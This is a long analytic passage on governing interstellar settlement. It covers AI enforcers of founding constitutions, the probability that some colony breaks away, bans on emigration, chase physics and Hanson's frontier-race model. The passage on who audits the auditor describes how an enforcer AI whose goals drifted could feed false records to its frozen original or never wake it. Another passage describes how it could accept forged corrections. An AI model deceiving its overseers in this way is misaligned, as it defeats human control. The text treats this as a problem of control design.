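The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. The scheme would fail if a disaster damaged most of them at once or an intruder edited four. More importantly, the code protects a file but has no bearing on how a running machine acts on it. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, an essay on whether people can control advanced AI, a critic objects that error correction does not carry over from one level of a system's operation to another. The objection seems right, though limited in scope. Perfect storage guarantees that the original will be available for the check, but the scheme still depends on how well the check works.

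### Who audits the auditor?

The enforcers under inspection would supply both the computer that the reloaded original runs on and the information it judges. An enforcer whose goals had changed could give the original false records or never wake it. London had the same problem when it relied on its employees to run the institutions that were supposed to restrain them.

The founders could make cheating harder by keeping several originals running all the time, giving each its own sensors and letting any one of them stop the others. A corrupt enforcer would then have to deceive or disable all of them at once. But if the originals are identical, a deception that works on one should work on all. Giving them different designs would avoid this, though the founders would then have several minds to vet.

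Outside inspection is of limited use. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty enforced by AI if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do. This would require tools for reading an AGI's goals from its weights. A colony could transmit its enforcer's weights to another star, but inspectors there could not tell whether the colony was running those weights.

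If the founders discover a flaw in an enforcer after launch, they can broadcast a correction, which even a colony too far away to reply could receive. But an enforcer that accepts corrections might also accept a forged one, or a genuine one from a home government that had changed. Refusing all corrections would avoid those dangers but leave any original flaws in place.

### Applying old rules to new conditions

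An original that wakes after 50,000 years knows nothing about what has happened since launch. Before it can rule, someone has to explain the new technology, the new kinds of people and the dispute. Two identical originals at different stars would hear different histories and could reach different rulings on the same clause. If the stars were 100 light-years apart, comparing their reasons would take 200 years, and by then each colony might have acted on its own ruling for generations.

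Short constitutions would have less of this problem. A rule such as "Do not attack another system" would also need interpretation, but less often than a rule about the good life or a fair economy. The scheme therefore looks more plausible for the kind of singleton that Bostrom describes as a subtle enforcer of a few background conditions than for one that tries to run a society in detail.

Freezing an enforcer so that it cannot learn preserves its goals, but the people it polices may learn to outwit it, and letting it learn so that it can keep up might change those goals. MacAskill proposes letting the enforcers learn while the frozen original checks them, so the original has to understand minds that may be far more capable than itself. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme option of forbidding any reasoning that could plausibly change an enforcer's values, which would end progress in philosophy.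 Such a ban might also hold back technology, since deciding how to use a new invention safely often raises philosophical questions.

The problem would be much smaller if the founders waited for technology to mature before sending anyone. The enforcers would then leave home knowing nearly everything they would ever need, and no colonist could surprise them with a new weapon. The founders would lose little territory by waiting, as long as no rival left first, but the plan assumes that discovery eventually ends.

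All these safeguards compare later behaviour with the original, so they cannot detect a mistake in the original. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI precisely the goals its makers intend. If the founders got the goals slightly wrong, the stored copies would preserve the error, the audits would enforce it, and every probe would carry it to a new star.

### One failure among a billion colonies

Hanson warns that even if a system of control is very reliable, a single lasting failure, in which some descendants escape and expand aggressively, could cancel out its success everywhere else. He expects this "single failure problem" to get worse as colonies become more numerous, spread farther apart and gain better technology.

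Suppose there are N colonies and each has the same independent chance p of ever breaking away. The chance that all of them stay loyal is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one breakaway is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

If each of a billion colonies has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, Np is 1 and the probability P that at least one fails is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Making each colony ten times more reliable lowers P to about 10%.

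| Chance that any given colony breaks away | Expected number of breakaways among a billion | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

These chances cover a colony's whole existence. If colonies last a million years, a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking away over that time means about one in 10¹⁵ per year. A billion colonies would occupy only about 1% of the galaxy's stars. If settlers reached 100 billion stars with the same reliability, the founders should expect about 100 breakaways. Nobody can estimate p, so these calculations show only how reliable the enforcers would have to be.

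Copies of one AGI, however, would not fail independently. If the billion colonies came in a million batches of 1,000, each batch stayed loyal or broke away as a whole, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking away, the chance of any breakaway would be 0.1%, down from 63% with independent failures. But each failure would lose 1,000 colonies. If all billion colonies stayed loyal or broke away together, the chance would be one in a billion, and a failure would lose them all. The expected number of lost colonies is one in all three cases.

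This makes identical copies look attractive, but only because the example gives a shared flaw the same tiny probability as a local accident. A more realistic model separates the two. Let q be the chance that the original has a flaw that eventually turns every copy against its purpose, and let p now cover only local accidents. Then

P = q + (1 − q)(1 − e^(−Np)).

If q is 1% and p is one in a trillion, P is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Better copying can't reduce the risk from that flaw. The founders could not be more confident in the whole civilization than in the design they launched. Using several different designs would make a total failure less likely, but it would create more ways for some colony to fail.

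A shared flaw might also stay hidden until something rare triggered it. If one colony in a million met the trigger, 1,000 would break away, perhaps thousands of years apart. The others might hear of the early cases in time to protect themselves, but only if their enforcers accepted corrections.

### When one breakaway matters

A breakaway colony threatens the rest only if it can grow or attack. A colony deep inside settled space has loyal neighbours on every side, and if it can't take their systems, it remains one colony among a billion. Its independence would matter to the people who lived there, and to founders who wanted perfect obedience, but it would hardly change the balance of power.

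A rebel colony at the frontier would have unclaimed stars within reach. If a billion evenly spaced colonies formed a ball, about 4.8 million of them, or 0.5%, would lie in the outermost layer. If each colony had a one-in-a-billion chance of rebelling, the chance of at least one rebellion in that layer would be about 0.5%, compared with 63% across all billion colonies. The lower figure is more relevant if colonies are equally likely to rebel at any age and spend only a small part of their existence at the frontier. But every colony in an expanding civilization starts at the frontier. If new colonies are the most likely to rebel, because the enforcers have not yet secured them, the chance of a frontier rebellion rises back towards 63%.

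A frontier rebel would not need advanced ships to spread through the galaxy. Wright and colleagues calculate that settlers with ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes could fill it in 100 million to a billion years if each colony launched one ship every 10,000 years. Hanson expects that a central government that understood this would be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond what it could manage.

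### Would colonies with the same goals be one singleton?

Suppose the enforcers work and every colony keeps the founders' goals, but messages take too long for the colonies to act together. Bostrom's definition can be read to mean either that the colonies form a singleton or that they don't.

On one reading, colonies with shared values form a single agency, since Bostrom uses the term broadly enough to include a set of values together with everyone who holds them. A shared moral code would also qualify if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour. Colonies could coordinate without communicating if their founders had agreed in advance on a map that assigned every star to a colony. The map would prevent a race between the colonies, and each could rely on the others to follow it because it knew what they wanted.

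On the other reading they don't, because a singleton must be able to stop any threat to its supremacy. If an enforcer fails at one star, the others may not learn of it for thousands of years, and there may be no one who can respond for the whole. Bostrom's moral code also depends on people being able to monitor and enforce compliance, which here they could do only locally. Colonies with the same goals might also respond to a new problem in incompatible ways. If two of them met an alien civilization, one might make peace while the other attacked.

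Identical copies in different colonies would be allies only if their goals concern the civilization as a whole. If each copy's goal is the success of its own colony, the copies are rivals, just as two equally selfish people are.

Within the Milky Way, where colonies can still affect one another, the first reading is defensible as long as the local enforcers stop every serious threat. It becomes much weaker once one of them fails and the rest can't respond. Once the expansion of the universe has permanently separated colonies, Bostrom's definition favours the second reading. Colonies in different galaxy groups would then be many singletons, even if they had identical constitutions.

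## Could a central authority stop groups from leaving?

An authority that doubts it could control distant colonies might prefer to have none. It would then have to police only one planetary system, where messages take minutes or hours to arrive. But it would have to stop every departure, because a group that gets away at nearly the speed of light may be impossible to catch.

### Why an authority might want to

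In the Overcoming Bias post on cosmic control, Hanson expects a strong world government to emerge within a few centuries and to manage population growth, economic competition and value drift, which many people already want governments to do. Independent colonies could undo this work by letting their populations explode, adopting new values or driving home industries out of business. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

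A government might also see little to gain from colonies it could not rule. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the economics of settlement, suggests that such a government could send missions to bring material home from other stars without settling any people or AIs there. But a machine that can cross interstellar space and mine another system could probably also found a colony, so the government would have to trust its miners as much as it would colonists.

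Fear of catastrophe could be a stronger motive. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) argues that in a colonized universe the risk of human annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall". Settlement is often described as insurance because a disaster on one world would spare the others, but some disasters could spread by themselves. Someone might release self-replicating machines built to destroy every settlement they find, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would expand at light speed, destroying everything in its path. Distance gives little protection against such events, and each independent system adds another group that could start one. If a billion systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of doing so, the average wait for the first catastrophe would be 1,000 years.

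The argument depends on whether such a catastrophe is possible. Physicists don't know whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, and well-defended systems might defeat the machines. If every disaster stays local, spreading out makes extinction less likely. The number of groups with dangerous technology matters more than the number of stars, and a crowded Solar System could contain many such groups. An authority could watch them more closely there but could do nothing about aliens with the same technology.

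### Hanson's four endpoints

Hanson coined the term "great filter" for everything that stops dead matter from developing into a civilization visible across space. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes four ways humanity's future could turn out:

1. Free expansion: largely independent expeditions settle other stars. Their descendants develop varied cultures, and Earth may later have to compete with them for control of its own territory.
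2. Catastrophe: a disaster prevents any new civilization from arising in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Constrained expansion: expeditions leave, but under permanent restrictions that stop them from challenging Earth or developing freely.
4. A permanent ban: a stable world government prevents anyone from leaving.

Hanson thinks a catastrophe that final is hard to cause, since even a full nuclear war today would not be enough. He calls constrained expansion "crazy hard" and includes it only for completeness. His single-failure problem would apply to the restrictions, since they would have to hold in every colony forever.

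A ban avoids that difficulty because the government only has to keep control of its home system. Hanson expects the trend towards a shared world culture and larger, more capable governments to continue, even if one civilization falls and another replaces it, or if AIs come to dominate society. Once technological progress ended, a world government would no longer need to adapt to new inventions, only to maintain its abilities and its hold on Earth.

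Hanson regards a ban on leaving as a loss, partly because it would keep humanity from the stars and partly because he thinks a single world culture adapts badly. Many separate cultures could try different ways of living, and the successful ones would spread. A civilization that stayed at home would also be at a great disadvantage if it met one that had been expanding for a billion years. He thinks better government might not help, because a government with the wrong values could use its greater competence to enforce the ban.

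The trend towards larger governments is some evidence that a world government could form, but it is much weaker evidence that one would ban settlement. The European powers kept founding colonies they struggled to control, partly because rivals would otherwise have taken the land. A world government would have no human rival, which makes a ban more plausible, but it might still want the resources or prestige.

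### Could a ban last for millions of years?

If a ban has the same small chance h of failing each year, its chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual failure rate of about one in 1.4 million, and for half a billion years, about one in 720 million. No government has lasted long enough to show that either rate is achievable.

A commenter on Hanson's post similarly objects that if half a billion years is long enough for civilization to recover from almost any disaster, it should also be long enough for someone to escape a ban. The comparison isn't exact, because a government can repair its own weaknesses, whereas nobody is working to keep a ruined civilization in ruins. But a single escape at any point in that time would defeat the ban.

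A brief coup could end the ban permanently, because with a Dyson swarm already in place, Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could leave for every galaxy in range within six hours. The government could reduce this danger by forbidding anyone to build a swarm, but it would then have to give up nearly all the Sun's energy. A general collapse would be less dangerous than a coup, because it would probably also destroy the industry needed for a launch, and a new government might restore the ban before anyone rebuilt that industry.

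Another commenter, replying to Hanson's account of the conflict over colonies, points out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea despite the world's strictest limits on emigration. An interstellar ban would have to prevent every escape forever. But a North Korean can escape on foot, while an interstellar fugitive needs a spacecraft and a powerful engine or launcher. Guards would only have to watch the places where people could build these, which is easier than watching everyone.

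The government's task would also be easier if few people wanted to go. Centauri Dreams (2017), a site about interstellar travel, quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that people with extremely long lives would have much more to lose from a dangerous voyage. In their argument, selection would favour those most attached to staying alive, and the resulting civilization would have "a profound commitment to stasis" and little interest in colonies.

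Wright and colleagues' objection to explanations based on a shared habit is weaker here, because only one system has to keep the habit. But a fear of travel wouldn't stop people from sending probes, since the sender could stay at home. One unusual person with access to a launcher would be enough to send one.

### Chasing a fugitive

Suppose a group escapes at speed v₁, and pursuers follow d years later at a higher speed v₂, with both speeds written as fractions of light speed. The fugitives cover L light-years in L/v₁ years. The pursuers reach the same point d + L/v₂ years after the escape. Setting the two times equal gives the distance at which the chase ends:

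L = d/(1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses the same relation to decide when a group should delay its own launch to build a faster ship.

If the fugitives have a 10-year head start at 0.9c and the pursuers travel at 0.99c, the fugitives take 1.1111 years to cover each light-year and the pursuers take 1.0101. The pursuers therefore gain 0.1010 years per light-year and catch up 99 light-years from home, 110 years after the escape.

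| Fugitives' speed | Pursuers' speed | Distance with a 10-year lead (light-years) | Distance with a 100-year lead (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 10 | 101 |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 99 | 990 |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 1,099 | 10,990 |
| 0.99c | 0.99c | never | never |

A central authority could easily catch a group that left in slow ships. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, a 2017 paper on when to launch interstellar missions, describes the risk that a later, faster craft will overtake an early probe. The risk shrinks near light speed, because engineers can't keep doubling a speed that is already close to the limit. If rebels leave early, better ships may overtake them, but if they wait for better ships, the authority will have them too. Sandberg concludes that a weaker group may do best by leaving early and in secret.

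Near light speed, even a large technical advantage helps pursuers little. A laser beam fired 10 years after fugitives leave at 0.99c would travel 990 light-years before reaching them, and would have spread out enormously by then. Interstellar gas also limits speed, and Sandberg calculates that radiation from it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12. Pursuers at that limit would need about 6,000 light-years to catch fugitives who left 10 years earlier at a factor of 10. A narrower craft could go faster, but the fugitives could use the same design.

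Pursuers who caught up with a fleeing ship would still have to match its speed to board it. In the 99-light-year chase, they would approach at 0.83c relative to the fugitives, since speeds this high don't simply subtract, and would have to lose all of that speed. A collision would be enough to destroy the ship, but the fugitives could change course or leave debris behind them.

They might also reach a star first. If it were 50 light-years away, they would arrive about five years before the pursuers and could begin preparing a defence.

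These examples all assume that the fugitives leave from the place where the authority is. If they instead fled outward at 0.9c from a colony 50 light-years away, the news would take 50 years to reach home. Pursuers who left home at 0.99c as soon as the news arrived would catch them about 1,045 light-years from home, more than 1,100 years after the escape. The authority could respond quickly only if it already had forces at the colony.

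At intergalactic distances, the expansion of space can make the escape permanent. For a colony 5 billion comoving light-years away, founded by ships travelling at 0.5c, the voyage uses up 10 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years in Olson's limit. If rebels leave the colony as soon as it is founded, the news uses up another 5 billion on its way home. Pursuers from home could then travel at most 1.6 billion light-years, less than a third of the way to the colony, so the rebels would escape even if they were much slower.

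This protection mainly helps people who are already far away. If fugitives leave at 0.9c and pursuers follow from the same place at 0.99c, the fugitives need a lead of roughly 1.5 billion years to cross a horizon before they are caught. The protection would disappear if dark energy faded enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, though fugitives who matched their pursuers' speed would still stay ahead.

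### Outrunning the law

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens when police chase criminals through space, or a powerful group tries to restrict a weaker one. They assume that future people will be capable of "recursive manufacturing", using each new supply of material to build more industry. As in the earlier plan for intergalactic settlement, they assume that people can copy natural processes. A small group could then carry a working industrial society in a few machines.

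Under these assumptions, they expect competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of light speed or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. Both strategies would be fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size. A dominant group could also use expansion to prevent flight, because fugitives would have nowhere to go if it had already occupied the surrounding systems.

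In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2015) says the chapter implies that rulers who understand that early fugitives can't be caught may begin a mass colonization themselves. Law enforcement would then have to travel ahead of the people it was meant to control. The authority would avoid losing the fugitives, but it would have agents in thousands or billions of distant systems, which is the problem a ban was supposed to prevent.

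Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes requiring every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a superintelligent AI. The AI would enforce a short code that protects property and forbids astronomical suffering and the destruction of the universe. It would have to prevent violations, since nobody could arrive in time to punish them. Launches might have to wait until people had agreed on the code. The proposal is a version of the constrained expansion that Hanson thinks nearly impossible, and it depends on the same unproven AI enforcement as the constitution that MacAskill describes. It also requires somebody to stop any probe that leaves without the AI.

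A dominant group could also hide its expansion. *Hidden universal expansion*, an essay about alien civilizations, supposes that an expanding power gives its neighbours a hundred years' warning. They might use the time to develop AI, capture their star's energy and launch escape ships that nobody could catch. The power would do better to conceal its large engineering projects until it had surrounded its neighbours.

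A commenter asks why the power would care, since the fugitives would leave behind an undamaged planet. The reply is that they might develop technology that could threaten the power during billions of years of flight. That reason is strongest if a small group can eventually become dangerous to a much larger one. Otherwise, letting the fugitives go would usually take fewer resources than pursuing them.

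### Stopping the launch

A group is hardest to stop once it has left and must be chased. Before departure, its members and equipment are within reach, and whoever controls most of the Sun's output has far more energy than they do. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times humanity's present power use.

Suppose one group sends a ship to Proxima Centauri at 0.1c on the same day that a rival begins dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm. The ship needs 42 years to arrive. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the rival finishes the swarm in 31 years. It then launches a probe at 0.5c, which takes eight and a half years to make the trip. The probe arrives more than two years before the ship, and the rival also controls the Sun.

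A ship travelling at 0.2c would reach Proxima first, after 21 years. But the rival's probes would still be first to reach any star more than about 10 light-years away. A group that wants the whole galaxy may therefore do better to secure the Sun before trying to reach another star.

The rival could also destroy the ship during construction or attack it while it was still accelerating, rather than wait for a race. If a laser pushed the ship, the rival could disable the laser. Anyone planning to escape would therefore have reason to carry their own fuel, which makes the ship much heavier. The table shows the mass needed to reach 0.5c and stop again, using Sandberg's figures for engine performance and excluding the mass of the engine and fuel tanks.

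| Cargo | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 30-gram replicator | 25 million tonnes | 300 kg |
| 500-tonne replicator | 420 trillion tonnes | 5 million tonnes |

An authority would almost certainly notice a ship of 5 million tonnes. A 300-kilogram craft would be much easier to build in secret, although its exhaust might still reveal it. Whether the authority could stop every launch therefore depends heavily on how small a self-replicating probe can be. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram design is possible, the authority might have to search every workshop in the Solar System that could make a fusion engine.

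An authority could try to block access to space much sooner, while nearly everyone still lives on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers whether one group could establish a self-sufficient base in space and then fill low Earth orbit with debris to keep others from following. It concludes that this probably wouldn't work. Better shielding could protect rockets, which spend only minutes in the dangerous region, and launching thousands of tonnes of debris quickly or secretly would be hard. Other countries could attack the launch sites or send their own craft before the route closed. A group strong enough to overcome this resistance could probably take over the world directly.

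The note is rough and covers the next two decades, so it gives little information about what a Dyson swarm could do. In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, an online discussion of the research, its author says that debris now seems much less important for long-term strategy, but that "much better launch-blocking strategies" that don't use debris could exist.

Sole control of the Sun's energy is therefore the authority's best chance of enforcing a ban. If several powers own parts of the swarm, each can launch its own probes, so a ban would depend on all of them keeping to it. The advantage would also end once the first colony had harnessed another star, because the authority would have to prevent launches there too and would learn of each one only years after the ship had left.

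## Would the fastest settlers take over the frontier?

If no authority stops the launches, groups with very different aims could set out, and nobody would choose which of them spreads farthest. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that competition would decide, because whoever reaches an empty system first gets it. After long enough, only descendants of the fastest settlers would remain at the frontier. Hanson could then predict much of their behaviour without knowing what kind of beings they were or what their founders had wanted.

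### The model

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A "seed", which might be a probe or a ship carrying minds, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony that later launches its own seeds.

Hanson's main assumptions are that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, that settlers have varied goals or goals that can change, that colonies are independent enough to act on those goals, and that the process continues long enough for small differences in speed to separate the lineages. He says that writers on alien civilizations commonly consider these assumptions, but that others would also be reasonable. To simplify the mathematics, he also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that systems are evenly spread, and that a seed gets only one attempt at landing.

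The model uses four quantities:

- R is what a colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years and paying for its launchers.
- C is the cost of one seed.
- N is the number of seeds the colony launches, so N = R/C.
- A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive a flight of x light-years.

If empty systems are waiting, each colony founds on average

G = N/A = R/(CA)

new colonies. Hanson calls G "generational growth". At flight speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years, counting both growth and flight, and moves the lineage forward x light-years. Its average speed is therefore x/T. A lineage with G below 1 dies out, so the leading edge belongs to whoever follows the plan with

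the greatest x/T for which G ≥ 1.

At the leading edge G must equal 1, which makes N equal to A. On average, one seed from each colony survives to found another colony, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. If G were higher, say 2, the colony could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds, or aim a little farther and lose more of them, and still replace itself. Either change would make the lineage faster, so a plan with G above 1 can't be the best.

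This result applies to a flat front. A round front has more and more systems ahead of it. Hanson's 2008 chapter on the same subject, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that settlers on a round front would slow down slightly so that more seeds survive.

### What a small advantage is worth

Suppose one lineage averages 0.51c and another 0.50c. After a million years they have covered 510,000 and 500,000 light-years, so the faster one leads by 10,000 light-years. The slower one will find every system in that gap already visited.

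The faster lineage also gains ground sideways. If the two start next to each other on a flat front, a faster group can travel at an angle, keeping level with the slower front while it cuts across. By Pythagoras, its sideways speed is

√(0.51² − 0.50²) ≈ 0.10c.

In a million years, a power that expands 2% faster than its neighbour would get only 10,000 light-years ahead, but it could cut the neighbour off along 100,000 light-years of frontier.

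Both lineages would have left the Milky Way long before then. Crossing the galaxy at 0.50c takes 200,000 years. In that time, the faster lineage would get 2,000 light-years ahead and gain about 20,000 light-years sideways.

A lineage that won this race would not be a singleton, because none of its colonies would take orders from the others. They would behave alike because colonies that behaved differently would have fallen behind.

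### Why the fastest settlers wait

An invented example shows how a colony would choose its launch date. The colony needs 10 years before it can launch its first seed. The number it can launch then doubles every year until year 50, and every two years after that. Seeds fly at 0.9c, and half of those still flying fail in each light-year. If the colony launches a million seeds, which takes about 20 doublings, on average one will survive 20 light-years.

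| Launch date | Seeds launched | Distance with one survivor | Flight time | Average speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 30 | 1 million | 20 light-years | 22 years | 0.38c |
| Year 50 | 1 trillion | 40 light-years | 44 years | 0.42c |
| Year 70 | 1,100 trillion | 50 light-years | 56 years | 0.40c |

The best time for a colony to launch is when its growth slows. Each doubling adds one light-year of range, so waiting speeds up the lineage as long as the colony is growing faster than its average since landing. At year 50, it has doubled 40 times, an average of 0.8 doublings a year. Growth then drops to 0.5 doublings a year, so further waiting slows the lineage down.

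Hanson proves the general rule for a constant failure rate: settlers at the leading edge don't launch until local growth has begun to slow.

In the same example, if seeds are made twice as tough, half of them fail every two light-years instead of every one, and a million will reach as far as a trillion plain seeds. Doubling the toughness again cuts the number to a thousand. In the model, halving the failure rate replaces A by its square root. A colony that would otherwise launch a trillion plain seeds should therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed to make it twice as tough.

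These exchange rates depend on the failure rate staying constant during the flight. Hanson found that this assumption gives an absurd result behind the frontier, where a seed would always do better to fly on than to compete for a crowded system, so none would ever land. The rule about waiting is more robust, because he also derives it without this assumption for a wave of settlement that has reached a steady shape.

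In the Solar System, the rule implies that settlers who want their descendants to lead the frontier should stay until the economy here slows down, which could take a long time. The world economy has recently doubled about every 15 years, and Hanson suggests in his 2008 chapter that a new kind of growth within this century might double it every two weeks. The rule also fits the earlier comparison in which a group that first built a Dyson swarm overtook a ship that had left for Proxima Centauri immediately.

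Fugitives who expect the authorities to ban launches may have to leave while growth is still fast, even though leaving then makes them slower. Hanson acknowledges that the start of settlement needs a better treatment of risk and changing technology than his model provides.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Most colonies would eventually fall behind the leading edge through bad luck, such as a late launch or a slow landing. More of their seeds would then reach nearby systems that were already occupied. Hanson calculates that each generation would on average fall farther behind, stay longer at each stop, and accept poorer kinds of system.

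Colonists who fell behind the front would have inherited the goals of ancestors who did whatever kept them there. They would keep trying to catch up instead of waiting for resources that take a long time to develop. They would strip whatever supports quick growth and move on, leaving most starlight and gas unused. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

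He offered this as a possible explanation for why the sky looks empty. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each one's light. A wave of alien settlers could have passed through long ago and left most stars looking untouched. The idea also predicts signs astronomers could look for, such as a distant front of new settlement, abandoned mines and launchers, and a shortage of resources that support fast growth. But the empty-looking sky only weakly supports the model, because astronomers would see the same thing if nobody had ever come.

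Hanson thinks the most serious omission from the 1998 paper may be slower settlers. A second wave could live on resources the first wave ignored. If it moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half (0.79³) of the volume the first wave had reached, and its members could have quite different goals.

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that the region behind the frontier would soon be "lively and full" even if only a few colonies left some members behind to develop their systems. A colony could do this with almost no effect on its place in the race. Those who stayed could repel later arrivals, because Hanson assumes that defending a system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. They could also send seeds to deserted systems nearby.

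Competition at the frontier hardly affects the goals of people who stay behind. It favors settlers who leave no one behind, but only weakly, so Hanson expects the goals of those who do stay to be somewhat arbitrary. The race might therefore determine how settlers live at the thin outer edge but have little effect on the much larger region behind it.

### The crucial era

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson also describes a "crucial era" when someone could still prevent the race. It begins when independent groups first become able to settle other stars. While the home system is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun settlers who break the rules. This becomes harder as its growth slows. Once enough settlers with varied goals are far enough away and moving fast enough, neither threats nor rewards from home can change what happens at the frontier.

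Settlers who want to win the race should leave when growth slows, which is also when a government that wants to keep control begins to lose its ability to catch them.

Hanson calls life at the frontier "hardscrapple", tough and without luxuries. Colonists put everything into growing and launching seeds, and ignore the damage they leave behind, though they could still find their lives worthwhile. Some might cooperate in long "threads", groups of related colonies that agree not to send seeds to the same system and to keep outsiders away, and this cooperation would survive wherever it made the group faster.

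He claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now. He says the most important conditions are enough variety among settlers, enough generations of settlement, and goals stable enough for descendants to resemble their ancestors. With many generations, one or two founding groups that want to win, whatever it takes, could be enough.

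### Racing first and pursuing other goals later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, challenged the idea that such groups would squeeze out everyone else. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin settling space at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could behave like Locusts until they had reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this is the first argument of its kind that he knows of.

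The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do after the race, in addition to the AI, star charts and great deal of engineering knowledge that any probe needs to build an industry. Shulman estimated that the instructions might enlarge this store of data by one part in a billion, and the data would be a small part of the probe's mass. He put the resulting loss of speed at about one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, much less than the random differences between voyages.

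A loss that small could still matter if there were always unclaimed systems in every direction, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. Under the standard cosmology this can't happen, because the expansion of space makes the affectable universe finite. If dark energy faded enough to remove that limit, Shulman's argument would be weaker, though a loss of one part in a trillion would still take an extremely long time to matter.

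The sideways calculation can test his claim more strictly. This table ignores cosmic expansion and shows how much a lineage loses at different speed penalties when it starts beside a faster one.

| Speed penalty | Falls behind, over 100,000 light-years | Loses sideways, over 100,000 light-years | Falls behind, over 10 billion light-years | Loses sideways, over 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
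| 1 in a trillion | about a million km | 0.14 light-years | 0.01 light-years | 14,000 light-years |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 light-years | 140 light-years | 10,000 light-years | 14 million light-years |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 light-years | 14,000 light-years | 100 million light-years | 1.4 billion light-years |

If the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a trillion, they would lose a strip narrower than a galaxy after crossing most of the reachable universe. Shulman's conclusion therefore holds if only storing their goals slows them down. It might not hold if they were permanently 1% slower, because they would lose far more territory.

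He also doubted that goals would change much along the way, because digital error correction would remove most of the mutations that natural selection works on. But error correction only preserves stored goals, so it would not remove Locusts who were there from the beginning.

The timing of the two launches also matters. In Shulman's example, the civilizations are 10 light-years apart. If the Locusts left more than about 10 years earlier at nearly light speed, they would arrive before the Eudaimonians had launched anything. Between rivals in the same solar system, an even shorter head start would be enough.

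### Patience

Hanson replied in the comments that the strategy could work. Settlers who controlled a large share of the early frontier could get a large share of the resources nobody had burned. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a system for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

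The reply is a good one for probes that do what their makers intended, but it doesn't explain why the makers would choose such a long delay. Assadi points out that people might have to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future, and is unsure that they would.

Hanson's later writing gives some reason to expect patience to spread. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that competition will eventually favour groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it. The Eudaimonians' foresight would then help them survive. But in *Long Views Are Competitive*, he warns that small weaknesses are more dangerous over a long horizon. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last another year, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades. By the same reasoning, a patient lineage would survive only if its patience put it at almost no disadvantage.

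### When saving resources costs speed

The Locusts might also have an advantage because they lose nothing they value when they destroy a system to go faster, while the Eudaimonians lose a place where people could have lived. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a group that burns an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a group that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would think this absurd, because it would be burning its raw material.

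Carlsmith distinguishes this from an ordinary wasteful race, in which everybody would prefer to slow down and an agreement could in principle help. Locusts have no reason to agree, since they want the burning itself. He also questions the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that groups with good values can avoid any disadvantage by copying whatever their rivals do. A group loses little by copying a strategy if that means carrying extra data, but not if it means destroying what the race was for.

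Shulman partly answered this. Early in the race, one settled system can lead to a huge number of others, so the Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever doing so increased the total they could eventually use. As the reachable universe filled up, each gain in speed would win fewer systems, and they could stop burning resources. They would have no reason to burn the last systems, because there would be no others left to reach.

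How much the Eudaimonians lost would depend on the engineering. If burning a galaxy produced a speed gain of one part in a trillion, they could refuse and hardly notice. But if the gain were a lasting 1%, they would lose 1.4 billion light-years of front over a 10-billion-light-year race by refusing. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics. Shulman gave no estimate of these gains, so his figure of one part in a trillion covers only the easier half of the problem.

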